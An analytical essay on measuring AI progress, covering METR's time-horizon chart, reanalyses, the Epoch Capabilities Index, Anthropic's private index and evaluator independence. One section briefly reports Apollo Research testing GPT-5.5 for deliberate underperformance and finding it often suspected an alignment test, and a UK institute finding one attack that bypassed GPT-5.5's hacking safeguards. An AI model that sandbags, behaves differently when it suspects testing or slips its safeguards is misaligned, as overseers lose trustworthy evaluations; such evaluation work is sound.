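| Fit another reasonable curve | Recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 35% |
| Count tasks longer than eight hours as eight hours | Recent models' 50% horizons fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for random error in human times | Leading models' 50% horizons fall by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |
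| Average successful human times with the arithmetic mean | Average human times rise by about 25% |

METR points out that most reasonable choices give results within its published confidence intervals. This is reassuring about METR's honesty but less so about the chart's precision, because the intervals are so wide. The choices also matter more when their effects point in the same direction, and most of the alternatives METR tried would lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Lowering only those horizons would make progress look slower.

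Other evaluators make choices of this kind too, but a reader who doubts Artificial Analysis's result on GPQA Diamond can look up Epoch AI's. Most people had only METR's figure for how long a software task the leading models could finish, and METR's fix in March changed it.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of individual runs, so outsiders can repeat its calculations and try different ones. But they have to accept METR's tasks, its record of which runs succeeded and its choice of human testers.

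METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, replaced this assumption with a spline, a flexible curve whose shape they estimated from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They found that tasks in METR's suite get steadily harder for AI the longer they take humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A modest improvement can therefore take a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to five hours requires a much larger one, even though METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

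Their curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. They estimated each model's underlying ability on the suite without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR may have measured ability on its own tasks rather well, even where its conversion into minutes was off.

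Under METR's assumptions, all of a model's runs on the same task should have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. Extra runs therefore add less information than they appear to, and METR would learn more by adding new tasks to improve the chart.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined METR's figures for how long each task takes humans. METR treats each figure as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a researcher's guess. Accounting for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Treating failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every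 variation.

If METR's testers all took twice as long as the people it wants to compare models with, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The line on the chart would move up, but its slope would be the same.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured growth rate. Suppose METR's figures showed the best time horizon rising from 1 hour to 12 in a year, a doubling every 3.3 months. If METR had overestimated how long its longest tasks take by a factor of two but timed the one-hour tasks correctly, the real rise would be from 1 hour to 6, a doubling every 4.6 months.

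METR lists the same worry among its limitations. For most of the longer tasks, it has no timing from a person who completed them, so it relies on estimates, and a systematic error in those could mislead people about how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which could mislead people in the same way. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

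Another reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 results. All four fitted almost equally well and showed similar past growth, but their forecasts differed greatly. METR's data can therefore support a claim about how fast horizons have grown, but can't settle whether growth will speed up or slow down.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with METR's human testers rather than with a fixed success rate. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, it measures the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than a person. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

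Much of that difference may arise because the new horizon is the point where the falling human and model curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. With constant slopes, a human curve about 72% as steep as the models' would be enough to turn a 6.8-month doubling time into a 1.9-month one. The human curve is also doubtful, because METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

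Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that all these calculations have a more basic problem, which is that no unit of AI capability always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for warming. If so, a chart can show that horizons are growing exponentially, but not that capability is. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a concrete example. People can still use the chart to see how long a task a model can finish, but the problem limits what they can conclude from a straight line.

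### New tasks and new domains

A replication needs its own model runs and, ideally, its own tasks and human completion times. Several groups have applied METR's method to other kinds of work, with mixed results.

METR itself measured time horizons outside software and found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On a set of video tasks, the time a human needed poorly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful work. Similarly, OpenAI found that the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, did not predict a model's success. METR's author expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work and doesn't know why it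 wasn't.

If a model's success rate doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the model has no meaningful time horizon, whoever calculates it. The point where its success curve crosses 50% then has little to do with task length.

The method worked better in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used a public collection of mathematical programming problems. METR's logistic curve and a rival formula, in which success declines exponentially with the time humans need, both ranked the models clearly and produced horizons of the same order of magnitude. According to the study, METR's method is useful and robust as a description but doesn't explain why models fail.

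These studies test whether METR's method works outside software. They can't confirm or correct its figures for software, because that would require another set of software tasks, timed by other people.

### Objections to the tasks and the testers

The most common criticism of the chart is that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived, drawing on METR's own list of differences. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgments. None involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

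METR's author concedes much of this. Developers train their models extensively on problems that a program can grade, so models are likely to do better on such problems than on the rest of a job. METR's own study of SWE-bench supports this, since maintainers accepted far fewer of the models' solutions than the automated tests did. But the author argues more narrowly that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude can show the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, even if each one is imprecise.

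The defence answers part of Witkin's criticism. If realistic work were always five times harder for AI than METR's tasks, METR would overstate every horizon but correctly measure how fast they grow. If the gap were growing, because developers were improving their models mainly on tasks that a program can grade, METR would overstate the growth as well. METR's data can't distinguish between these cases, because a program could grade nearly all the tasks in the first two versions. The judgment tasks in the November update are a first attempt to tell the two cases apart.

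Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. A horizon of 12 hours for METR's testers might be only a few hours for those engineers. This difference matters a great deal for judging which jobs a model can take over at a particular company, but much less for estimating the doubling time, provided that METR's testers were slower by the same factor on short and long tasks.

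In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't measure reliable performance. METR agrees that some work needs success rates of 98% or more, but the suite is far too small to measure them. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than version 1.1 of the suite contains in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could reach 99%.

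### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to answer the question of realism with data from real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI agents complete tasks for the companies' researchers. Naam puts the horizon for an 80% success rate at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own, because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools.

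Extrapolations of METR's chart give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about current abilities and, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly, about the rate of progress too.

The comparison is less damaging to METR than it looks. The 33-fold gap is between OpenAI's 16 minutes and an 80% horizon of almost nine hours, but METR never measured one that long. That figure comes from extending METR's trend with a separate index of model capabilities. The longest 80% horizon that Naam takes from METR's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also accepts that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If OpenAI's researchers were that much faster, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold.

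The choice of an 80% success threshold also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, and one through the March figures crosses it at about 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon would have doubled roughly every five months.

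This rough calculation uses only two figures per month and assumes that a typical task lies in the middle of its range. It gives much shorter horizons than METR's, but a pace not far from METR's. OpenAI's data would then support the critics' view of how much work models can take over today and, at least at the 50% level, METR's estimate of how quickly this is changing.

However, Naam's evidence comes from the developer's own reporting. OpenAI decided which tasks to count and estimated both how long they would take a person and whether the agents had succeeded. Nobody outside the company can repeat this work. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as the agents improve, and that would hide some of the progress. It is also unclear which result would serve OpenAI's interests, because a high success rate advertises its agents but a modest one might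 calm fears that AI research is about to run without people.

Unlike Naam's figures, METR's data come from artificial tasks, but those tasks stay largely the same from one model to the next, and outsiders can check the calculations. Using Naam's figures instead would replace dependence on one outside group with dependence on two developers.

### One programme or several

There is a good case for having a single organisation run this measurement. The chart's main achievement is to put models with horizons ranging from seconds to many hours on one scale. If different groups had measured the early and recent models, any difference between their testers or harnesses would have looked like faster or slower progress.

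Cost is another argument for a single programme. METR describes building tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive", and says it did the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result. It still could not get successful timings for most of its longer tasks. Only skilled people can provide these timings, each attempt can take a day or more, and many attempts fail. If two programmes split the available money and testers, both might have too few long tasks to measure the best models.

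But if a single programme makes a mistake, there may be no other measurement to reveal it. METR's calculations mistakenly penalised steep curves until March 2026. Outsiders could have found that error because it was in the statistics, but errors in the private tasks or the human times are much harder to find from outside. A single benchmark is also easier to game, because developers have only one kind of test to prepare for. METR also warns that its limited capacity may cause it to measure new models late or not at all.

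The argument about consistency is weaker than it looks. A second programme would need to measure the same models over the same period and calculate its own doubling time. It wouldn't have to reproduce METR's horizons, and probably couldn't, since its testers would be faster or slower. As long as its methods stayed the same, most of the differences between the two programmes would cancel out, just as a constant evaluator effect cancels when one evaluator compares two models. People currently have to assume that the pace doesn't depend on the choice of tasks, and they would know that it does if one programme found a doubling time of four months and the other eight.

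There is also a cheaper option, which is to check the part of METR's work that matters most and that reanalysis can't reach. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value, and that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three. Those errors are large for one task but shrink when averaged. If another organisation obtained one successful timing for each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, and METR had only estimates for them, the comparison would show the average error in those estimates to within a factor of about 1.6. (This assumes that the errors on different tasks are independent.)

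The work would take at least 250 hours of skilled labour, plus time for failed attempts, and METR would have to trust the other organisation with its private tasks. It could settle whether METR has systematically misjudged its longest tasks, on which the recent part of the chart depends, and it would take far less effort than building a second suite. It would not answer Witkin's complaint that the tasks are unrealistic.

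## When several indicators rest on the same data

Someone who distrusts METR's chart can consult other indicators of AI progress, but these partly rely on METR's results or on each other. Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks, includes METR's time horizons. Anthropic keeps a private version of that index, which borrows much of Epoch AI's data. Some forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work extend METR's trend. In 2026 most of this evidence pointed to rapid progress, though the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the indicators were independent.

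### How much agreement is worth

One indicator corroborates another only if it would probably have given a different result when the other was wrong. If METR overestimated how long its tasks take people, another group that timed different people on different tasks would probably not make the same mistake, so a matching result from that group would be good evidence for METR's estimate. But a forecaster who started from METR's figures would repeat the mistake.

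A formula puts a number on this. Take n equally accurate indicators, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent indicators divides the variance of the error by n. Correlated errors make that variance larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the number of independent indicators that would be equally informative is

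n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five indicators whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2, independent indicators. A thousand would count as only 1.25, because averaging does not remove the error they share.

This differs from the effective number of sources, which measures how evenly a collection of scores is spread across sources. Five organisations could each supply a fifth of the scores and still share most of their errors.

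In the formula, ρ is the correlation between the indicators' errors, not between the indicators themselves. Two good measures of AI progress will rise together because AI is improving. Nobody knows the true level of AI capability, so ρ can't be calculated directly. The best substitute is to find out where each indicator's data came from.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can't separate two models that both score near 0%, or two that both score near 100%. Models released years apart therefore rarely have a useful benchmark in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. Their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and it assumes that

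score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

Here is an invented example with every slope set to 1. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73% on a hard one, so each model's capability is 1 unit above its benchmark's difficulty. A and B have no benchmark in common, but model C scored 88% on the easy benchmark (2 units above its difficulty) and 50% on the hard one (level with its difficulty). The hard benchmark must therefore be 2 units harder, which makes B 2 units more capable than A.

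An error in one model's score can also distort the measured gap between two others. If C's developer had inflated C's score on the easy benchmark from 73% to 88%, the true gap between the benchmarks would be 1 unit, as would the true gap between A and B. The inflated score would have doubled both measured gaps to 2 units. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so a single score usually matters much less.

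Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark combinations. The index now uses a Bayesian version of the method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which gives each model a range of plausible values. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

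The slopes determine how well a benchmark separates models near its difficulty level. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, are equally difficult on this scale, but a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A gap of a few ECI points between two models therefore shows up much more clearly on ARC-AGI.

Google DeepMind funded the research, and two of its staff co-authored it. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the index itself as an independent Epoch AI product.

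### Where the index gets its scores

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks, which supported index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, including GPQA Diamond and the versions and tiers of FrontierMath. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the remaining 14 from developers' reports.

METR Time Horizons is one of the 32, so the index uses METR's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says the figures come directly from METR's own analysis. The index needs every score on a scale from 0 to 1, but the documentation doesn't explain how a horizon measured in hours is converted to that scale.

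The developer-reported benchmarks are mostly old, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The strongest current models score close to 100% on many of them, so a small exaggeration would barely change their ranking. It could affect the trend more, because if developers' figures for 2023 models were too high, the index would overrate those models and understate progress since then.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the effect of this selection, because those scores are published whether they are high or low. But the index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, which favours models tested at many settings.

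How benchmarks are divided also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight. FrontierMath enters the index as two benchmarks, Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The split isn't arbitrary, because the tiers differ in difficulty, but any quirk common to all of FrontierMath counts twice.

### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic took most of the roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public dataset, but most of the several hundred benchmarks were internal. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't recompute Anthropic's figures without the private results.

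Few models and benchmarks appear in both halves of the data. They link the two halves, as model C does in the example, so an error in one of them could shift all of Anthropic's models relative to everyone else's. Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI values are not directly comparable.

Anthropic uses the index to help judge whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research, which is a threshold in its safety policy. It fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the second line began. Anthropic said it was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the new model's score. It concluded that the faster progress was real but came from human research, and said the evidence for this was too sensitive to publish in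 detail.

In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 158.2 to 169. It considered this roughly in line with the trend since Mythos Preview and saw no sign of further acceleration. An outside check on such a conclusion may also depend on the company's data. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold depended on it, for example. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites that estimate against the company.

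Others soon drew conclusions from the AECI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* inferred that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. Anthropic had shared the scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the values off it, fitted a line relating them to METR's time horizons, and predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview.

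Anthropic's test results were the only new measurements of Mythos Preview in that chain. The line fitted the earlier models almost perfectly, but both quantities had risen steadily from one model to the next, and almost any two series that do so will correlate. The longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours, as the post acknowledges, so METR couldn't have confirmed the prediction. METR's eventual figure of at least 16 hours is compatible with both 40 hours and 20 hours.

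### From METR's tasks to forecasts

METR's original study produced new evidence at every stage, because METR ran the models and timed the people itself. The evidence in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) was partly new, because the update added 73 tasks but kept most of the old ones.

A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, then used version 1.1 to calculate that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of developers' computing budgets, but still concluded that the pace suggested a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence.

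The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates METR's 80% horizon to estimate when AI could take over an AI company's coding. It has considered values from about 3 to 125 years for the horizon this would require. Even three years of full-time work is about 200 times as long as the longest task in version 1.1.

| Step | New | Reused |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original study | Model runs and human times | Nothing |
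| METR's version 1.1 | 73 tasks and new model runs | 155 tasks and the oldest models' scores |
| *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* | An argument about how long fast growth will last | METR's measurements |
| AI Futures Project | A judgement about the horizon needed to automate coding | METR's trend |

The last two steps add reasoning but no measurements of AI. If METR has misjudged how long its hardest tasks take people, both forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

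People can also reuse the data to reach the opposite conclusion. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results and found that the fastest growth was already over. Their paper and the forecasts are different interpretations of the same dataset, so it would be wrong to count them as conflicting measurements.

Data reuse is harder to spot when an index comes in between. Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that converts their capability scores into METR's time horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation. Under that equation, the growth in their scores implied that horizons were doubling about every four months. Because METR's own horizons determined the conversion, this result is not independent support for METR's recent doubling time. Ho and colleagues also used the equation to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks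 by October 2028.

METR's results on other people's benchmarks provide stronger support. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) found that time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems were doubling every two to six months. Flaws in METR's own software tasks would not affect these figures, although METR still did the analysis.

Reviews of the field face the same problem. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They call these approaches independent and say the consistent shift strengthens the signal, though they add that all have significant limitations.

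They are partly right. The median date for human-level AI in the survey they cite moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, before METR's chart existed, so the chart can't have caused that shift. But anyone who answers a survey or bets on a prediction market today may well have seen the chart. An error in it could now affect forecasts that don't mention METR.

### From four metrics to one acceleration

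Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the pace of progress. In their best fit, capability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They noted that METR's time horizons also seemed to have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later made the same comparison and reported an acceleration of 90% for the ECI and 40% for METR's time horizons.

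Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four metrics. For each metric, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the later data.

| Metric | Who produced the scores | Input to the ECI? | Acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Epoch AI, leaderboards and developers | – | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | METR | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Epoch AI and MathArena | Epoch AI's benchmarks are | Yes |
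| WeirdML index | An outside leaderboard | Yes | No |

On the three metrics that accelerated, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. The report's contribution was to compare curves fitted to existing scores.

Three of the four metrics are accelerating, but one of them, the ECI, includes the other two at least in part, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. (The table uses the September list of inputs. Epoch AI's correlation analysis, which includes models only up to late 2025, suggests that METR's horizons were already in the index by April.) The ECI also includes dozens of other benchmarks, so it still adds some evidence.

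METR's time horizons and the mathematics index are the most useful pair because different groups gave the models different tasks. A mistake in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans can't affect the trend in mathematics scores. The two therefore corroborate each other well on the claim that progress in programming and mathematics sped up around 2024.

The two metrics are much weaker evidence for a claim about AI in general. Software can check the answers in both fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other kinds of work. If so, both metrics overstate the general acceleration for the same reason. The correlation between two indicators' errors therefore depends on what people use them to show.

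WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers' recent training has not focused on. This could explain why its results show no acceleration. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal an acceleration.

The tests could also have contributed to the bend. Many reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time as the models that do well on them, and METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. If the statistical models link these different tests and tasks poorly, steady progress could look like a sudden speed-up in both the ECI and METR's chart.

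### Whether many benchmarks cancel out one mistake

One defence of an index is that it dilutes errors. METR supplies one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks, so even a serious mistake in its results should barely move the index.

A mistake confined to one benchmark is diluted, though less than the number 59 suggests. Models in Ho and colleagues' data had about seven scores each on average. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, the range in which a score is most informative. For a model that barely meets this requirement, one wrong score could distort a sizable part of the evidence.

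Adding more benchmarks doesn't dilute errors that the benchmarks share. If the errors correlated at only 0.2, seven benchmarks would count as 3.2 independent ones and 59 would count as 4.7. Developers could cause such a shared error by tuning their models to do well on benchmarks in general. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which could make those models look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

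Epoch AI's analysis of how benchmarks correlate appears to support the index. Across about 15 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which means that models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI takes this as a reason to summarise capability in one number.

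But it also warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are close enough that different benchmarks may rank them differently.

Adding older models to a sample can raise the correlation between two benchmarks without making either better at ranking recent models. Suppose general ability and the skills specific to each benchmark contribute equally to the variance in scores among recent models. Two benchmarks will then correlate at 0.5. If adding older models triples the spread of general ability, its variance grows ninefold and the correlation rises to 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9.

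It would also be a mistake to use 0.73 as ρ in the formula, which would reduce 59 benchmarks to about 1.4. The 0.73 is a correlation between scores, and much of it must come from real differences between models. The benchmark correlations can't show how much comes from shared errors.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their overall ECI would predict. Software benchmarks therefore all tend to overstate Claude's general ability, and adding ten more of them to the ECI would probably raise Claude's score without showing that it had become more capable in general.

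Epoch AI publishes its data, and Ho and colleagues published their code, so anyone can refit the public index without METR's horizons, or without any coding benchmarks, and see whether the acceleration remains. Only Anthropic can do this with the AECI. It tried removing groups of benchmarks and models, and reported that the size of the upward bend varied significantly.

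## What outside evaluators depend on

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. METR, for instance, takes no payment from AI companies, but when it studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, Anthropic supplied the data and decided how much of it to make public. Readers can better judge an evaluator's independence by looking separately at its funding, its access to models and data, its choice of questions, its freedom to publish, and its staff's ties to the companies they assess.

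### Five parts of independence

METR depends on donations. Most come from private philanthropies such as the Audacious Project, according to The Indian Express, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits in return for help with testing their models. METR says it uses this free access for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the credits save it money. It could probably afford to buy them, since METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026.

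Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI for FrontierMath and from Google DeepMind for the research behind the ECI. It still published a low score for OpenAI's o3. Artificial Analysis is a company and needs customers, so it matters how much of its income comes from the developers it ranks. Governments run the British and American institutes.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly test models that anyone can use, so a developer would have trouble shutting them out. The same is true of CAISI's tests of open-weight models. But METR and the government institutes need a developer's consent to test a closed model before its release, however much funding they have.

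An evaluator's conclusions can depend on how much access the developer gives it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it understood that a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI also let Apollo read the model's reasoning, which showed clear signs in 52% of those runs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison runs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this and found the result more reassuring than it was.

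A developer can also influence the questions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, OpenAI provided the malicious requests. The institute still found a single method of attack that worked for all of them, but the result covers only the requests OpenAI provided. Artificial Analysis writes or chooses its own questions but takes some settings from developers.

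An evaluator that is independent of developers may still not be free to publish. CAISI's own government ordered it to stop publishing its assessments. A contract can also restrict what an evaluator says. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI restricted what it could say about the funding of FrontierMath.

Staff ties are the hardest part to judge. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two Google DeepMind employees co-authored Epoch AI's paper on the ECI. METR also has ties outside the companies. It shares a building with other AI safety groups, one floor below the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts extrapolate METR's trend. This closeness could affect which questions METR's staff find urgent and which results they find believable, though it gives them no reason to flatter developers.

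### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development, because AI that greatly accelerates its own improvement could suddenly acquire dangerous abilities. METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text.

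METR has probably seen more of Anthropic's work than most outsiders have seen of any frontier developer's. METR's list of its sources, which thezvi quotes, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures for computing power, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did some of the analysis, and commented on the work.

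METR's main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's private version of Epoch AI's capability index. On that index, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't cover every way the comparison could mislead. For example, METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster, the estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, which could exaggerate the acceleration, but METR saw signs that the index sometimes understates real-world effects.

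The cause was harder to establish. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that.

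METR considers such self-reports difficult to interpret, but a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI did slightly more than half of the work 12 times as fast and the rest went at its old speed, all of the work would take about half as long. The slow part would then largely determine how much faster Anthropic could go.

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would hold back progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive, and that information might have changed METR's view again.

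METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's interests are more mixed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the company was planning to sell shares publicly that month. Evidence of fast progress could attract investors, but it could also embarrass a company whose chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in the company's own safety policy.

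### The redactions and their defence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

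METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR thinks is ideal for a question this important.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. McCandlish thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the matter and would soon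 publish its own analysis.

The safety argument has some force. If one company has doubled its pace of research by using AI in a certain way, a public description could help its rivals do the same. But both of Anthropic's reasons apply to the same passages, so readers can't tell whether a given redaction prevents a danger or protects a lead over competitors. The safety argument is also a reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from every other reviewer. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality, could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

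Without such a reviewer, readers can check only part of the report. They can compare the estimate with earlier ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Readers can also watch progress on public benchmarks. If METR is right about the bottlenecks, that progress should not stall before late 2027 for any of the reasons METR examined.

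They have to trust that Anthropic's private scores are accurate and that the company didn't withhold anything that would change the conclusions. They also have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration AI caused and on the reasons for expecting it to continue. These last two points matter most for judging the danger and depend most heavily on the redacted evidence.
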